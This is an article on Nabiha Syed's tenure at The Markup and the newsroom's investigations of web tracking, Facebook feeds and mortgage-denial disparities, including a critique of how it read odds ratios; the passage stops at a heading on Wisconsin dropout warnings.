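# Nabiha Syed, The Markup and its investigations of algorithms

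## Syed's role at The Markup and the newsroom's working rules

Nabiha Syed is an American media lawyer who ran The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom in New York, from August 2019 until June 2024. The Markup investigates how companies and public agencies use technology and how this affects people, such as drivers whose insurer sets prices with a hidden formula. It began publishing in February 2020. In April 2024, CalMatters, a larger nonprofit newsroom that covers California politics, took it over. In July 2024, Syed became head of the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser.

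The Markup specialises in algorithmic accountability journalism, which tests what automated systems do to people and examines who is responsible. Many of its investigations cover automated decision systems, software that scores, ranks or sorts people, or recommends how to treat them, in areas such as lending, housing, schooling or policing. Owners seldom allow inspection of these systems, so reporters use outside audits, which are tests by people who do not run the system and do not need its owner's permission. An audit may find a disparity, a measured difference in outcomes between groups, but a disparity alone does not show its cause. An audit may also count false alarms, cases the system flags as high risk that turn out not to be. According to The Markup's own count in February 2021, audits of algorithms made up most of its first year's coverage. The approach came from ProPublica, another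 nonprofit newsroom, where Julia Angwin and colleagues had reported in "Machine Bias" that software for scoring defendants' risk was biased against Black people.

### The founding and the split of 2019

Angwin and the data journalist Jeff Larson left ProPublica in April 2018 to build a newsroom where people with technical skills would join investigations from the start. Angwin complained that in most newsrooms, a reporter finishes the interviews and then orders data from the data desk "like it's a hamburger". They brought in Sue Gardner, who had run the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, as executive director. Schmidt (2018) reported in *Watch out, algorithms* that they started with $23 million, including $20 million from Craig Newmark, the founder of the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Angwin expected the money to last about four years.

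Gardner fired Angwin on 22 April 2019, before The Markup had published any articles. Five of the seven editorial staff resigned in protest. Angwin had already written to Newmark asking him to intervene, and the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) printed her letter in full in *The Markup ousts editor in chief Julia Angwin, prompting resignations* (2019). She wrote that Gardner wanted The Markup to be a "cause" rather than a "publication", rated job candidates higher the more negative they were about technology companies, and had pressed for headlines such as "Facebook is a dumpster fire".

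Gardner denied any change of mission. In CJR's *Here's what happened inside The Markup* (2019), she said the editor disliked the executive half of the job and had hired three people by December, when the plan called for seven. The spreadsheet she showed CJR ranked candidates on many criteria, including work history and attitude to the industry. Gardner defended the attitude criterion as a check for scepticism in a field full of rewritten press releases. She said the headline came up in a talk about being direct.

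The two accounts are closer than the quarrel suggests. In September 2018, when the founders were still working together, The Markup's mission statement already committed it to "raise the cost of bad behavior and spur reforms". Nobody disputed that the newsroom should want its work to have consequences, but the founders disagreed over whether a view of the industry should influence hiring and headlines before the evidence was in. Angwin told CJR that they might have found a compromise.

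The funders announced that they would reassess their support, and Gardner and Larson left. In August The Markup (2019) announced that Angwin would return as editor-in-chief, with Syed as president, and that each would report directly to an independent board. The decision to fire the editor, which Gardner had made as chief executive, would now belong to the board.

### What Syed ran and what the editors ran

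Syed came from BuzzFeed, where as associate general counsel she had led the defence against lawsuits over its publication of the Steele dossier, a set of unverified allegations about Donald Trump and Russia. She had also litigated for access to police disciplinary records and, before that, checked investigations for libel at The New York Times. This experience was relevant to The Markup, which published statistical findings against named companies and gathered much of its data by automated copying from websites, and could expect disputes over both. Angwin had warned Newmark that an advocacy line would leave The Markup open to legal challenge, and a list of reporters ranked partly by their opinion of the industry could have been used against it in a libel case.

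Syed mainly handled money and organisation. According to the résumé in DirectWomen's *Nabiha Syed* (DirectWomen helps women lawyers find seats on company boards), she raised $32 million, took the staff from zero to 30, negotiated the labour contract and oversaw the sale. The first two claims may be rounded up. The announcement of her appointment already named twelve colleagues, and it is unclear how much of the $32 million overlaps with what the founders had raised before she came. The figure of 30 is close to an independent count of 28 staff when CalMatters took over. Nieman Lab's *Big tech is watching you. Who's watching big tech?* (2020) found a newsroom of 19 at the launch.

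The editors were responsible for the journalism. Angwin was the top editor until April 2022, when she became editor-at-large and Stephen Adler, who had previously led the Reuters newsroom, became interim editor (The Markup, 2022). Sisi Wei took over that August. She had worked at ProPublica and then helped run OpenNews, a support network for journalists who code. The Markup (2022) announced that she would provide editorial leadership and oversee every function of the newsroom. Angwin left The Markup in February 2023.

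The editors shared credit with their reporters. Wei told Tameez (2022), in *A bigger focus on the human impact of technology*, that the best work comes from reporters and that she would not decide anything about coverage before hearing from them. In her farewell letter, Angwin described a checklist that reporters filled in before starting a project, which listed the number of people affected first and novelty lower down (The Markup, 2023). She credited Surya Mattu with building Blacklight, a tool that scans websites for tracking, and with assembling the newsroom's panel of Facebook users, who were recruited and agreed to share data about what they saw or did online. She also credited Leon Yin with the statistical analysis of Amazon's search results and Emmanuel Martinez with reporting on mortgages.

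Syed therefore influenced the stories indirectly. She and the board led the search for Angwin's successor. Wei had not wanted to be an editor-in-chief anywhere, but changed her mind in conversations with Syed. Syed also wrote for the site, mostly letters to readers and interviews with researchers. The Markup's ethics policy bars donors, board members and others "outside The Markup's editorial process" from seeing a story before it runs. It does not specify whether Syed, who was both chief executive and a libel lawyer, counted as outside that process.

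### The rules and what they cost

Most news sites carry trackers, code that sends information about a page's visitors to another company. One of the best known, the Meta Pixel, sends Facebook's owner, Meta, information about what people do on other organisations' websites. In *A Letter from the President*, published for The Markup's launch, Syed promised readers that the site would not track them, would collect as little data about them as possible and would never make money from it. She did not think a newsroom could investigate the trade in personal data while "shackled to it".

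To keep the promise, staff spent five weeks before the first story ran looking for a company to send the newsletter. They rejected eight, including Mailchimp, the biggest, before Revue, a small Dutch firm, agreed to build a version without user tracking. Nieman Lab reported that apparently no customer had asked for one before. A lasting drawback was that Syed could not find out who opened the newsletter or how long anyone stayed with an article, evidence that other publishers show to advertisers and donors. She asked marketing professors how publishers had dealt with audiences in 1985. The Markup planned listening sessions in half a dozen cities and advertised on the New York subway.

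The Markup promised not to track individual readers, but it still counts visits. Its servers log which pages people request, and Angwin knew by 2023 that the articles on method often drew more traffic over time than the stories they supported. To show its worth, the newsroom pointed to the effects of its work. Its biography of Syed mentions 21 references in Congress and dozens of class-action lawsuits. The Markup compiled those figures itself, and a lawsuit shows that somebody found a story useful but doesn't show that a company changed.

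The Markup's ban on tracking also ruled out advertising, since online advertisements usually contain trackers. Angwin had already ruled out advertising in 2018, before Syed's tenure, along with corporate and government money. That left foundations and rich donors to pay for what Gardner, in the same interview, called an even more expensive form of the most expensive kind of journalism, with a small audience. Partly because of this dependence, The Markup bars donors from reading stories in advance and requires articles to disclose anything readers might see as a conflict of interest, such as a mention of a project that a donor supports.

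Show Your Work is The Markup's name for publishing the method behind an investigation and, where possible, its data and code. Angwin was its chief author. According to her biography in *Team*, from Proof News, the newsroom she later founded, she codified the practice so that "anyone could check or refute the conclusions". The first investigation, into car-insurance prices at Allstate, was published with a technical account of more than 5,000 words and 21 footnotes, and its data and code were posted publicly on GitHub. The practice requires reporters to put the weak points of their work in writing. Martinez could not get mortgage applicants' credit scores, because the government does not release them, and he listed this gap, where a critic of the finding would start, among the limitations of his analysis.

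This kind of work is slow. The newsroom spent nearly a year measuring how far Google favoured its own products in search results, which Angwin conceded most users had probably noticed already. Reporters also cannot always publish the material they hold. Angwin gave the example of Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency who went to prison after the FBI identified her from clues on a printout that another news site had shared. Under Wei, the newsroom extended its openness by publishing story recipes, guides that let other newsrooms repeat an investigation in their own area. One helped local reporters compare the internet deals offered in different neighbourhoods.

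Before publication, The Markup gives the subjects of its stories the data, code and analysis and asks them to find mistakes. Angwin called this step, which is unusual for a newsroom, "adversarial review". She reasoned that nobody has a stronger motive to find an error than the company the story would embarrass. Outside statisticians and specialists also check the method, but The Markup keeps the article itself private until publication.

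This gives the subject a long warning. Allstate had the analysis in November 2019 and the story ran the following February, which left the company enough time to prepare a defence or change the product. Allstate declined to answer detailed questions and raised no specific objection to the statistics. Since it had the code, its silence is some evidence that the statistics were right, but not strong evidence, because a company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing either way. The Markup also accepts only on-the-record statements from a spokesperson it can name, so it does not quote a company that will speak only anonymously.

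### The sale and The Markup inside CalMatters

Syed told Nieman Lab for *Seeking "innovative," "stable," and "interested"* (2024) that she had been thinking about a merger "in a general way" for some time. David Boardman, who chaired The Markup's board, came up with the idea of merging with CalMatters and suggested it to its chief executive, Neil Chase, over drinks one evening after a conference. Syed argued that merging would save money and that The Markup's stories had the most impact when they were local. Its reporting had led Los Angeles to become the first city to outlaw digital discrimination by internet providers.

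No money changed hands in the deal, which Chase described to Axios, in *California news nonprofit CalMatters acquires tech news nonprofit The Markup*, as bringing the staff over and merging two bank accounts. CalMatters had 72 employees and about $12.5 million in philanthropic funding, while The Markup had 28 employees and $5 million. Nobody lost a job. Chase insisted that neither side needed rescuing, but The Markup no longer had its own chief executive or editor-in-chief. Chase remained chief executive of the combined organization, and Kristen Go remained its editor-in-chief. Wei became chief impact officer, and Syed stayed on for a time as an adviser before leaving.

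In 2026 The Markup is a website and a set of skills within CalMatters' newsroom. The Markup's *Team* page lists 26 people, with Chase, Go and Wei at the top, and includes a statistical journalist and a "journalism engineer" who work for both titles. CalMatters' beat reporters also publish on The Markup's site. For example, Adam Echelman, who covers higher education, wrote The Markup's *California tried to protect students' data. Tech companies found loopholes* (2026). Colin Lecher, who was at The Markup before the sale, still does data work there, including an analysis of military contracts for The Markup's *Defense tech has unleashed a new weapons boom in Southern California* (2026). At the time of the sale Chase told Nieman Lab that he would not refuse a story for being less than "100% California", but both of these pieces focus on the state. The Markup once spent a year on Google, whereas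 CalMatters' job advertisement, *Tech Reporter*, calls for frequent stories as well as long investigations, with particular attention to state policy.

The privacy promise was the awkward part of the merger. When Markup staff raised it at an open house soon after the announcement, Chase replied that he respected and admired it. He said CalMatters collects data on its readers for purposes such as inviting those who live near an event and not offering people a newsletter they already get. He told the staff that what would happen to the promise was "one of the several things that we haven't figured out yet".

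The two sites have since kept separate rules. Under its privacy policy, which has a list of suppliers dated October 2025, The Markup still does not use cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser, and does not intend to show advertisements. The main exception is the donation page, where code from the payment company Stripe may track a visitor who clicks to give. CalMatters uses cookies and Google Analytics on its own site to record a visitor's device, location and behaviour, and sometimes age and gender. It also sells space to sponsors, but it does not sell personal data, and it honours browser settings that opt out of tracking. Syed's promise still holds on The Markup's site, but it does not cover people who read the newsroom's work on CalMatters' site.

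## How The Markup recorded web tracking and Facebook feeds

The Markup kept trackers off its own site and built tools to record how other companies used them. Reporters cannot see most tracking by looking at a page, because websites send out data about visitors in the background, sometimes without the site owner's knowledge. Two projects, Blacklight and the Pixel Hunt, captured data leaving people's browsers. A third, Citizen Browser, captured what Facebook showed people, since every user sees a different feed.

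### Blacklight

The Markup (2020) launched Blacklight, Surya Mattu's tracking scanner, as a free public tool that September. One site it scanned was spartapride.org, which serves transgender people in the military. Zajac, who built the site, said she did not track users, because some might not be out. According to The Next Web (2020), which republished the story, she knew of three trackers: cookies from the Twitter and Facebook "like" buttons, and one from Disqus, a commenting service that came with a $59 website theme. Blacklight found 21 ad-tech companies tracking her visitors.

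When a user enters a web address, Blacklight opens an automated browser with no history and loads the site's homepage and one other page, picked at random. While the pages load, it logs the scripts that run and the requests the browser sends to other computers. It then applies seven tests, which The Markup's *How We Built a Real-time Privacy Inspector* describes in detail.

| Test | What it detects |
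|---|---|
| Third-party cookies | An outside company stores a small file in the browser that identifies the visitor on other sites carrying that company's code. |
| Ad trackers | The page contacts an address that appears on public lists of advertising and tracking code. |
| Key logging | The page sends off what a visitor types before the visitor presses "submit". Blacklight fills the boxes with invented details and searches for them in the outgoing data. |
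| Session recording | The page loads a script from a company known to record visitors' clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. |
| Canvas fingerprinting | A script draws a hidden image and identifies the device by small differences in how the image comes out, which works even if the visitor blocks cookies. |
| Facebook tracking | The page sends Facebook data in the format of the Meta Pixel. |
| Google remarketing | The page contacts a Google service that lets the site's owner show advertisements to past visitors elsewhere on the web. |

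Finally, Blacklight looks up each outside address in a database of trackers and their owners compiled by DuckDuckGo, a search company. The user gets a report that names the companies and compares the site with popular ones.

For the launch, Mattu and Aaron Sankin ran the tool on the 100,000 most popular websites and got results from 81,617. Of those, 87 percent loaded third-party cookies or tracking requests. Google's tracking technology was on 74 percent of the sites and Facebook's was on 33 percent. The median site loaded seven ad trackers. More intrusive methods were less common. Fifteen percent of sites loaded session recorders, 6 percent used canvas fingerprinting and 4 percent logged keystrokes.

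Some of these figures are probably a little high. Blacklight runs on Amazon's servers, as many malicious bots do, and a site that suspects a bot may fingerprint it for security. To measure the effect, The Markup scanned 1,000 of the sites again from a home connection in New York. It found canvas fingerprinting on 8 percent of them, compared with 10 percent from Amazon's servers, and key logging on 4 percent, compared with 6 percent. Two points is not a small gap for a practice that the full survey found on only 4 percent of sites.

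Blacklight also cannot detect intent. For example, a site may log keystrokes to offer autocomplete. Companies with recording scripts on a page usually record only a sample of visits. The report omits trackers on pages that Blacklight did not load. The Markup therefore tells users to treat a result as a first inspection and to investigate further before accusing anyone.

People had run more than 10 million Blacklight scans by the time Ramsey Isler, The Markup's director of product, interviewed researchers who relied on the tool. In *We Asked Researchers About How They Use Blacklight*, they said they wanted to see how tracking changed over time and what European visitors encountered, but Blacklight recorded a single moment, from an American address. The Markup has kept adjusting Blacklight as trackers change, adding a second list of advertising code in May 2023 and updating the detection of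 Google Analytics in July 2025. In October 2024 it also released Blacklight Query, which scans sites in batches.

### The Pixel Hunt

Blacklight had found the Meta Pixel on 30 percent of popular sites, but The Markup explained that Mattu did not know what data those pixels were sending. The tool could not log in to a hospital account or file a tax return, so in January 2022 the newsroom joined with Rally, a research project run by Mozilla, whose foundation Syed later led. Volunteers installed a Firefox extension that copied whatever the pixel sent to Meta from the sites they visited.

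By 25 April the project had 5,447 volunteers and had recorded 2.6 million packets of data, according to The Markup's *How We Built a Meta Pixel Inspector* (2022). About three quarters were of types that the pixel sends by default once a site owner installs Meta's code, such as the page's address, its title and the text of any button the visitor clicks.

The volunteers were not representative of the American public: among those who answered the questions, 79 percent were male and 78 percent were white. The extension also missed data that sites send to Meta directly from their own servers, and ad blockers hid more. These gaps would matter for an estimate of how much the average American is tracked, but the reporters mainly used the volunteers to find sites worth testing. For the tax stories, they then opened accounts themselves and reproduced the leaks while watching the outgoing traffic in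 Chrome's developer tools, so those findings did not depend on a representative sample.

For the hospital investigation, reporters tested the websites of Newsweek's top 100 American hospitals. On 33 of them, clicking a button to schedule an appointment sent data to Facebook along with the visitor's IP address, a number that can usually identify a household. The Markup's *Facebook Is Receiving Sensitive Medical Information from Hospital Websites* (2022) gave the example of University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center, where the data included the doctor's name and the search term the reporters had used to find her, "pregnancy termination". The pixel was also in the password-protected patient portals of seven health systems. On five of these, the extension recorded it sending volunteers' details, including the names of their medications and their allergic reactions.

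Former regulators told the reporters that the hospitals might have broken HIPAA, the federal law that restricts how health providers share patients' information. The law does not cover Facebook. Meta did not answer the reporters' questions, but its spokesman wrote that its systems remove sensitive health data they detect before it can be stored for advertising. New York's financial regulator had reported in 2021 that this filter was not yet accurate, and The Markup could not establish whether Meta had stored or used any of the hospital data.

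Houston Methodist was the only hospital to explain itself in detail. It argued that a click on "Schedule Appointment" reveals nothing about a patient, because the person may not complete the booking or may be booking for a relative. The hospital still removed the pixel a few days later. By mid-September, 28 of the 33 hospitals had removed it from their booking pages or blocked the data, according to The Markup's *Meta Faces Mounting Questions from Congress on Health Data Privacy* (2022). Novant Health, in North Carolina, notified 1.3 million people of a possible data breach.

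In November 2022 the reporters turned to five tax-filing services. The Markup's *Tax Filing Websites Have Been Sending Users’ Financial Information to Facebook* (2022) traced how each piece of data got out, which also helps to show who was responsible:

- H&R Block's site sent information on health savings accounts and children's college costs because it was in the titles of pages, which the pixel collects by default.
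- Ramsey Solutions' site sent income and refund amounts because they sat inside a drop-down summary that the pixel treated as a button.
- TaxSlayer's site sent phone numbers and the names of filers and their dependents through a matching feature that was off by default when The Markup tested it.
- TaxAct's site sent income, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, and refunds, rounded to the nearest hundred. The pixel sends such amounts only if somebody has set it up to do so.
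- Intuit's TurboTax sent usernames and sign-in times, but no financial information.

Meta repeated that its rules forbid advertisers to send sensitive information and that it filters out what it can detect. The filter blocked a TaxAct field labelled as student loan interest but let income through. Ramsey said it had not known that the pixel collected tax information. TaxAct did not say whether or why it had configured the pixel to send dollar amounts. By the day after publication, all the services except TurboTax had removed the pixel from their filing sites, and TurboTax had stopped sending usernames. TaxAct was still sending financial data to Google.

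### Regulators and courts

Federal agencies acted on both sets of findings. In a 2023 congressional report led by Senator Elizabeth Warren, lawmakers re-examined the tax companies and called their conduct reckless. That September, the Federal Trade Commission warned the companies that sharing data could bring fines of up to $50,000 per incident, The Markup's Colin Lecher reported.

In December 2022, the health department issued guidance for hospitals, which it revised in March 2024. The guidance treated a visitor's IP address as protected health information when a tracker linked it to a visit to a public page about a particular illness or doctor. The American Hospital Association sued, and in June 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down that part. He reasoned that visiting a page about a disease does not show that the visitor has it, much as Houston Methodist had argued to The Markup. The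 ruling left in place the guidance on pages behind a patient's login, where the reporters had found the most detailed records.

Patients had sued over hospital trackers before the Pixel Hunt began. Mass General Brigham had agreed in January 2022 to settle for $18.4 million without admitting wrongdoing. But the investigation gave lawyers much more evidence, and they filed at least five class actions against Meta over hospital data by that September.

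In the main health case, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled in 2023 that patients could pursue claims under a federal wiretap law, a California privacy law and Meta's own contract with users, according to Reuters' *Meta Platforms must face medical privacy class action* (2023). Meta's defence, as summarised in MediaPost's *Meta Must Face New Privacy Claims Over Pixel Tracking At Health Sites*, was that the pixel is legal and that the company tells developers not to send health data. In autumn 2026, the court certified four classes of Facebook users, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*. Richards (2026) reported the decision on 4 November in *Judge certifies four classes in Meta Pixel health data class action*. Certification lets the users sue as groups but does not settle whether Meta broke the law.

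Taxpayers suing over tax-filing sites have had less success. On 30 March 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to certify a class in their case, as Meta's lawyers, Gibson Dunn (2026), announced. The plaintiffs had wanted a nationwide class, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Without one, people must sue individually or in smaller groups, which makes a claim over one tax return hardly worth bringing.

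Cases against hospitals have had mixed results. Duke Health agreed to a $3.7 million settlement, which a court provisionally approved in March 2026 (Harrison, *Duke Health's $3.7M Pixel Privacy Deal Gets Initial OK*, 2026). That July, a California appeals court found that patients of Adventist Health could sue as a class (Horvitz & Levy, *Class certification warranted for hospital’s alleged use of tracking-pixel software*, 2026). In October, however, a Seattle hospital won because Washington's wiretap law did not forbid what it had done (MediaPost, *Court Sides With Hospital In Suit Over Meta Data Sharing*, 2026).

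In September 2025, Houston Methodist also won, because the court found that it had not used the pixel intending to violate HIPAA. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Hospital Cleared of Wiretap Liability Over Meta Pixel* (2025) reported that two advertising agencies had assured the hospital the pixel was safe, and that the judge's order mentioned the Markup journalist who had warned the hospital that it wasn't. The Markup's evidence could establish what a website sent but was much less useful for proving a hospital's intent.

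### Citizen Browser

Facebook's feed was harder to study than a website because no two users see the same one. After the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of users, Facebook restricted the tools that outsiders had used to collect posts. It still offered researchers CrowdTangle, a service that counted a post's reactions and shares but not how many people saw it.

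The Markup decided to pay people to share their feeds for a project named Citizen Browser, and announced a representative panel of 1,200 (The Markup, 2020). A survey firm invited a balanced national sample, but about 95 percent of those invited never completed registration, many because they did not want a stranger's software on their computer. Panelists also needed the Chrome browser on a desktop or laptop, which excluded anyone who goes online only by phone.

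The people who remained were older and better educated than the public. *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* reported that 5.6 percent of the panel was Hispanic or Latino, compared with 16.4 percent nationally. Trump voters made up 28 percent of the panel, although he won 47 percent of the vote. People with no more than a high-school education made up 16 percent of the panel, compared with 38 percent of the public.

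One to three times a day, the app opened Facebook in a browser signed in as the panelist. It saved the news feed and the pages where Facebook suggests groups to join, and kept the shared links, advertisements, public posts and recommendations. It did not record what panelists did on Facebook or read their private messages. Software then removed names, photos, comments and friend requests before any journalist saw the data, and deleted the original after a month. Julia Angwin wrote in The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Forensics Tool* (2021) that the system had taken eight engineers ten months to build.

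The panel's best-known finding was that Facebook kept recommending political groups after saying it had stopped. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress under oath in October 2020 that the site no longer recommended them. That December, 12 of the 100 groups it recommended most often to more than 1,900 panelists were political, according to The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021). Political groups made up almost a quarter of the top 100 for the panel's 508 Trump voters and 15 percent for its 1,214 Biden voters. Facebook had recommended one group to 19 percent of the Trump voters, and that group's administrator had posted an event called "#StormTheCapitol".

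The panel's imbalance hardly weakens the main finding. Facebook had promised not to recommend political groups, so a few hundred people who received such recommendations were enough to show that it had broken the promise, whoever they were. The comparison between Trump and Biden voters depends much more on who joined the panel.

Facebook replied that it was investigating, and later that month it extended the ban for the "long term", as Sonnemaker (2021) reported in *Facebook says it won't promote political groups in the 'long term'*. From February to June only one of the panel's top 100 groups was political, according to The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021). Still, just under a third of panelists received at least one recommendation for a political group.

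The panel could not show why this had happened, but the explanation emerged from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave to Congress. The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) described two faults. Facebook judged whether a group was political by its last seven days of posts, so a group that went quiet on politics for a week could be recommended again. The recommendation system also used saved copies of the list of banned groups, some a day or two old. Facebook's staff attributed almost 90 percent of the views of these recommendations to groups moving on and off the list.

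A second study, The Markup's *Trump’s False Posts Were Treated with Kid Gloves by Facebook* (2021), examined the warnings Facebook attached to posts after the election. In December and January, more than 2,200 panelists saw 682 flagged posts. Most of the flags, 588, were a standard link to election information. Facebook and its fact-checkers used the label "false" only 12 times, and never on a post by Donald Trump, although his posts received the most flags. When he claimed that a Biden victory was "statistically impossible", the note underneath said only that the US has laws and institutions to protect its elections.

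When the standard link is not counted, 9.3 percent of Trump voters on the panel saw a flagged post, compared with 2.4 percent of Biden voters. The difference may simply reflect whom they followed. Facebook declined to comment on data it could not validate, though The Markup had given it the data behind the story. The Markup also could not use the panel to count false posts that Facebook had already removed.

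The same difficulty affects Split Screen, a public tool that set the feeds of different groups side by side. The Living Library's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* quotes the method, which was to compare two weeks of data at a time from a pool of 2,601 people who had taken part by March 2021. Biden and Trump voters saw different news, but their own choices of friends and pages could have contributed to the difference. The Markup acknowledged that it could not tell why Facebook had shown anyone a particular post.

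The Markup's first Citizen Browser story, by Corin Faife, covered Facebook's decision on 16 December 2020 to lift its ban on political advertisements in Georgia, which was about to hold two Senate run-offs. Campaign sites that bought advertisements then became a third of the main sources of election content in the feeds of 58 Georgia panelists, displacing news outlets. Facebook replied that people always see more political content as an election approaches. The advertisements could not have run under the ban, so Facebook's decision explains why they appeared. It is less clear from the data whether the decision also explains the decline of news, because no other state held the same election with the ban still in place.

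In September 2021 Citizen Browser began to collect less data. The Markup found that Facebook had added junk text to the hidden labels that screen readers use to interpret a page for blind people. The project's software used some of those labels to find the private details it had to delete. New York University's Ad Observatory, a similar project, also lost data until its team found a way around the change.

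In The Markup's *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data* (2021), Facebook said it had not changed the code to block research. The timing looked bad because Facebook had disabled the NYU researchers' accounts the month before, but the change also hampered ad blockers, which Facebook had its own reasons to defeat. Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* described the disruption as temporary and said Facebook would find the Pixel Hunt harder to obstruct, because the volunteers' extension worked on websites that Facebook did not control.

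## How The Markup tested automated decisions

The Markup's reporters could watch trackers in a browser, but software that scores borrowers or students runs on its owner's computers, where they couldn't observe it. They therefore worked mostly from results, such as who got a loan, which students graduated and where crimes took place.

### Mortgage denials

In August 2021 Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner reported that American lenders were more likely to refuse mortgages to people of colour than to White people with similar finances. They used records that most lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975. The government publishes these records without applicants' names.

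Martinez had published a similar analysis in 2018. Lenders objected that it left out three things they consider: the share of income an applicant spends on debts, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the credit score. The government began releasing the first two in 2019, and Martinez tested whether they explained the gap.

In *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, Martinez (2021) described cutting the 2019 file from more than 17 million applications to about 2.4 million. He kept applications for conventional loans, which the government does not insure, to buy homes that the buyers would live in. He also dropped applications without a clear outcome, such as those the applicant had withdrawn.

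He then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while the other factors stay the same. If *p* is the probability of denial, the model has this form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the application, and each *b* is the weight that best fits the data. One *x* equals 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a White one. Raising *e* to the power of that *x*'s weight gives the odds ratio, which is the odds of denial for a Black applicant divided by the odds for a White applicant who matches on everything else in the model. Martinez's model controlled for 16 variables besides race, including income, loan amount, debt ratio, type of lender and the racial make-up of the neighbourhood.

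An odds ratio is easy to mistake for a ratio of probabilities. If lenders deny 10 percent of White applicants, the odds of denial are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. An odds ratio of 1.8 for another group means its odds are 0.2, which corresponds to a denial rate of 0.2 / 1.2, or about 16.7 percent. If 1.8 were a ratio of probabilities, the rate would be 18 percent.

| Group | Odds ratio | Increase in likelihood, as published | Denial rate if lenders deny 10% of similar White applicants |
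|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.8 | 80% | 16.7% |
| Native American | 1.7 | 70% | 15.9% |
| Asian/Pacific Islander | 1.5 | 50% | 14.3% |
| Latino | 1.4 | 40% | 13.5% |

The Markup treated odds ratios as ratios of probabilities. Martinez counted a metropolitan area as having a disparity if lenders were "at least 50 percent more likely" to deny one group, but he tested for this with an odds ratio of 1.5 or above. He also wrote that applicants with debt payments of at least half their income were 45.6 times as likely to be denied as those with healthy debts. That cannot be right as worded, because lenders turned down roughly 10 percent of White applicants with lower debts, and 45.6 times that is 456 percent. If 45.6 is an odds ratio, a 10 percent denial rate would rise to about 84 percent.

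The error exaggerates the disparities but doesn't reverse any of them. It matters more where the odds ratio is large. In Chicago, the odds ratio of 2.5 for Black applicants would raise a 10 percent denial rate to about 22 percent, not 25 percent.

Martinez tested 959 metropolitan areas and found disparities of this size in 89. Most of the areas had too few applications to give a useful result. He also ran the model on large lenders and named seven with especially wide disparities, including the mortgage companies of the three biggest home builders. All seven replied that they follow the law. Fairway Independent Mortgage said its own analysis, which included applicants' credit, found no significant disparity. Movement Mortgage also said its analyses did not support the finding but gave no details.

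### What the credit scores explained

The industry objected mainly that Martinez still lacked applicants' credit scores. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending* added that regulators do not judge fair lending from denial disparities in this data alone. Trade groups also complained that he had left out government-backed loans, which many buyers with low scores use. Martinez answered that researchers often study those loans separately from other loans because their terms and standards differ.

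The Markup's *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage Approval Algorithms* (2021) gave two answers to the complaint that its analysis lacked credit scores. The first was that industry lobbying had helped keep the scores out of the public data. That is a fair reply, but it does not show what the scores would have revealed. The second answer offered better evidence. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which holds the data, had compared applicants with similar scores and found that lenders were still 50 to 120 percent more likely to deny Black applicants than White ones.

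But lenders consider both credit scores and debt, and neither comparison matched people on both. The CFPB matched them on scores, and Martinez matched them on debt. The missing scores probably mattered, since the median score of Black applicants for standard conventional loans was 35 points below that of White applicants. The story's claim that the two groups "looked almost exactly the same on paper" was therefore stronger than the data supported.

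Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) later used the full, confidential records of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* The records included credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting software, which lenders consult before deciding. Most of this software is run by the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it is not allowed to take race into account.

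Lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of White applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before rounding. When the economists compared applicants with the same software recommendation, the gap fell to 4.3 points. It fell to 2 points when they also matched applicants on credit score, debt, loan-to-value ratio, income and lender. The remaining gaps for Hispanic and Asian applicants were about 1 point.

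Adding two percentage points to an 8 percent denial rate would mean 25 percent more denials, well short of The Markup's 80 percent. The figures are not directly comparable, because the economists included refinancing and government-backed loans. Still, given their results, credit scores would probably have explained much of the disparity Martinez found.

Bhutta and colleagues also suspected that some of the last 2 points came from risks missing even from the confidential data, such as an applicant's savings. To test this, they measured how strict each lender was with White applicants. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, and the most lenient had almost none. This pattern would arise if strict lenders applied the same standards to everyone and minority applicants more often fell short of them. The study was published in the *Journal of Finance* in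 2025.

Neither study settles whether mortgage lending is discriminatory, because discrimination takes more than one form. A lender can treat two people with the same risk differently because of their race, which is disparate treatment, or apply a rule that ignores race but hurts one group more without a good business reason, which is disparate impact. The Federal Reserve economists looked for disparate treatment and found little. They left open whether every race-blind rule was justified, and noted that lenders often set stricter standards than the software even when the government bears most of the risk.

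The Markup's story was largely about such rules. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required lenders to use Classic FICO, a credit score built on data from the 1990s that ignores on-time rent payments. If a score underrates Black applicants, comparing people with equal scores removes that unfairness from the result. The disparity Martinez found could include both the effect of a flawed score and real differences in default risk, and the public data cannot separate them.

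In response to the findings, Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, warned lenders that they might face investigation. The Markup's *Legislators, Regulators Call for Additional Scrutiny of Mortgage-Lending Industry After Markup Investigation* (2021) reported that federal agencies cited the outlet's work when they announced a campaign against redlining, the practice of refusing to lend in minority neighbourhoods. A few weeks after the reporters began asking about its algorithms, Fannie Mae announced that its software would start counting rent payments. It did not say what had prompted the change, and campaigners and lenders had been asking for better credit scoring since 2014.

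### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

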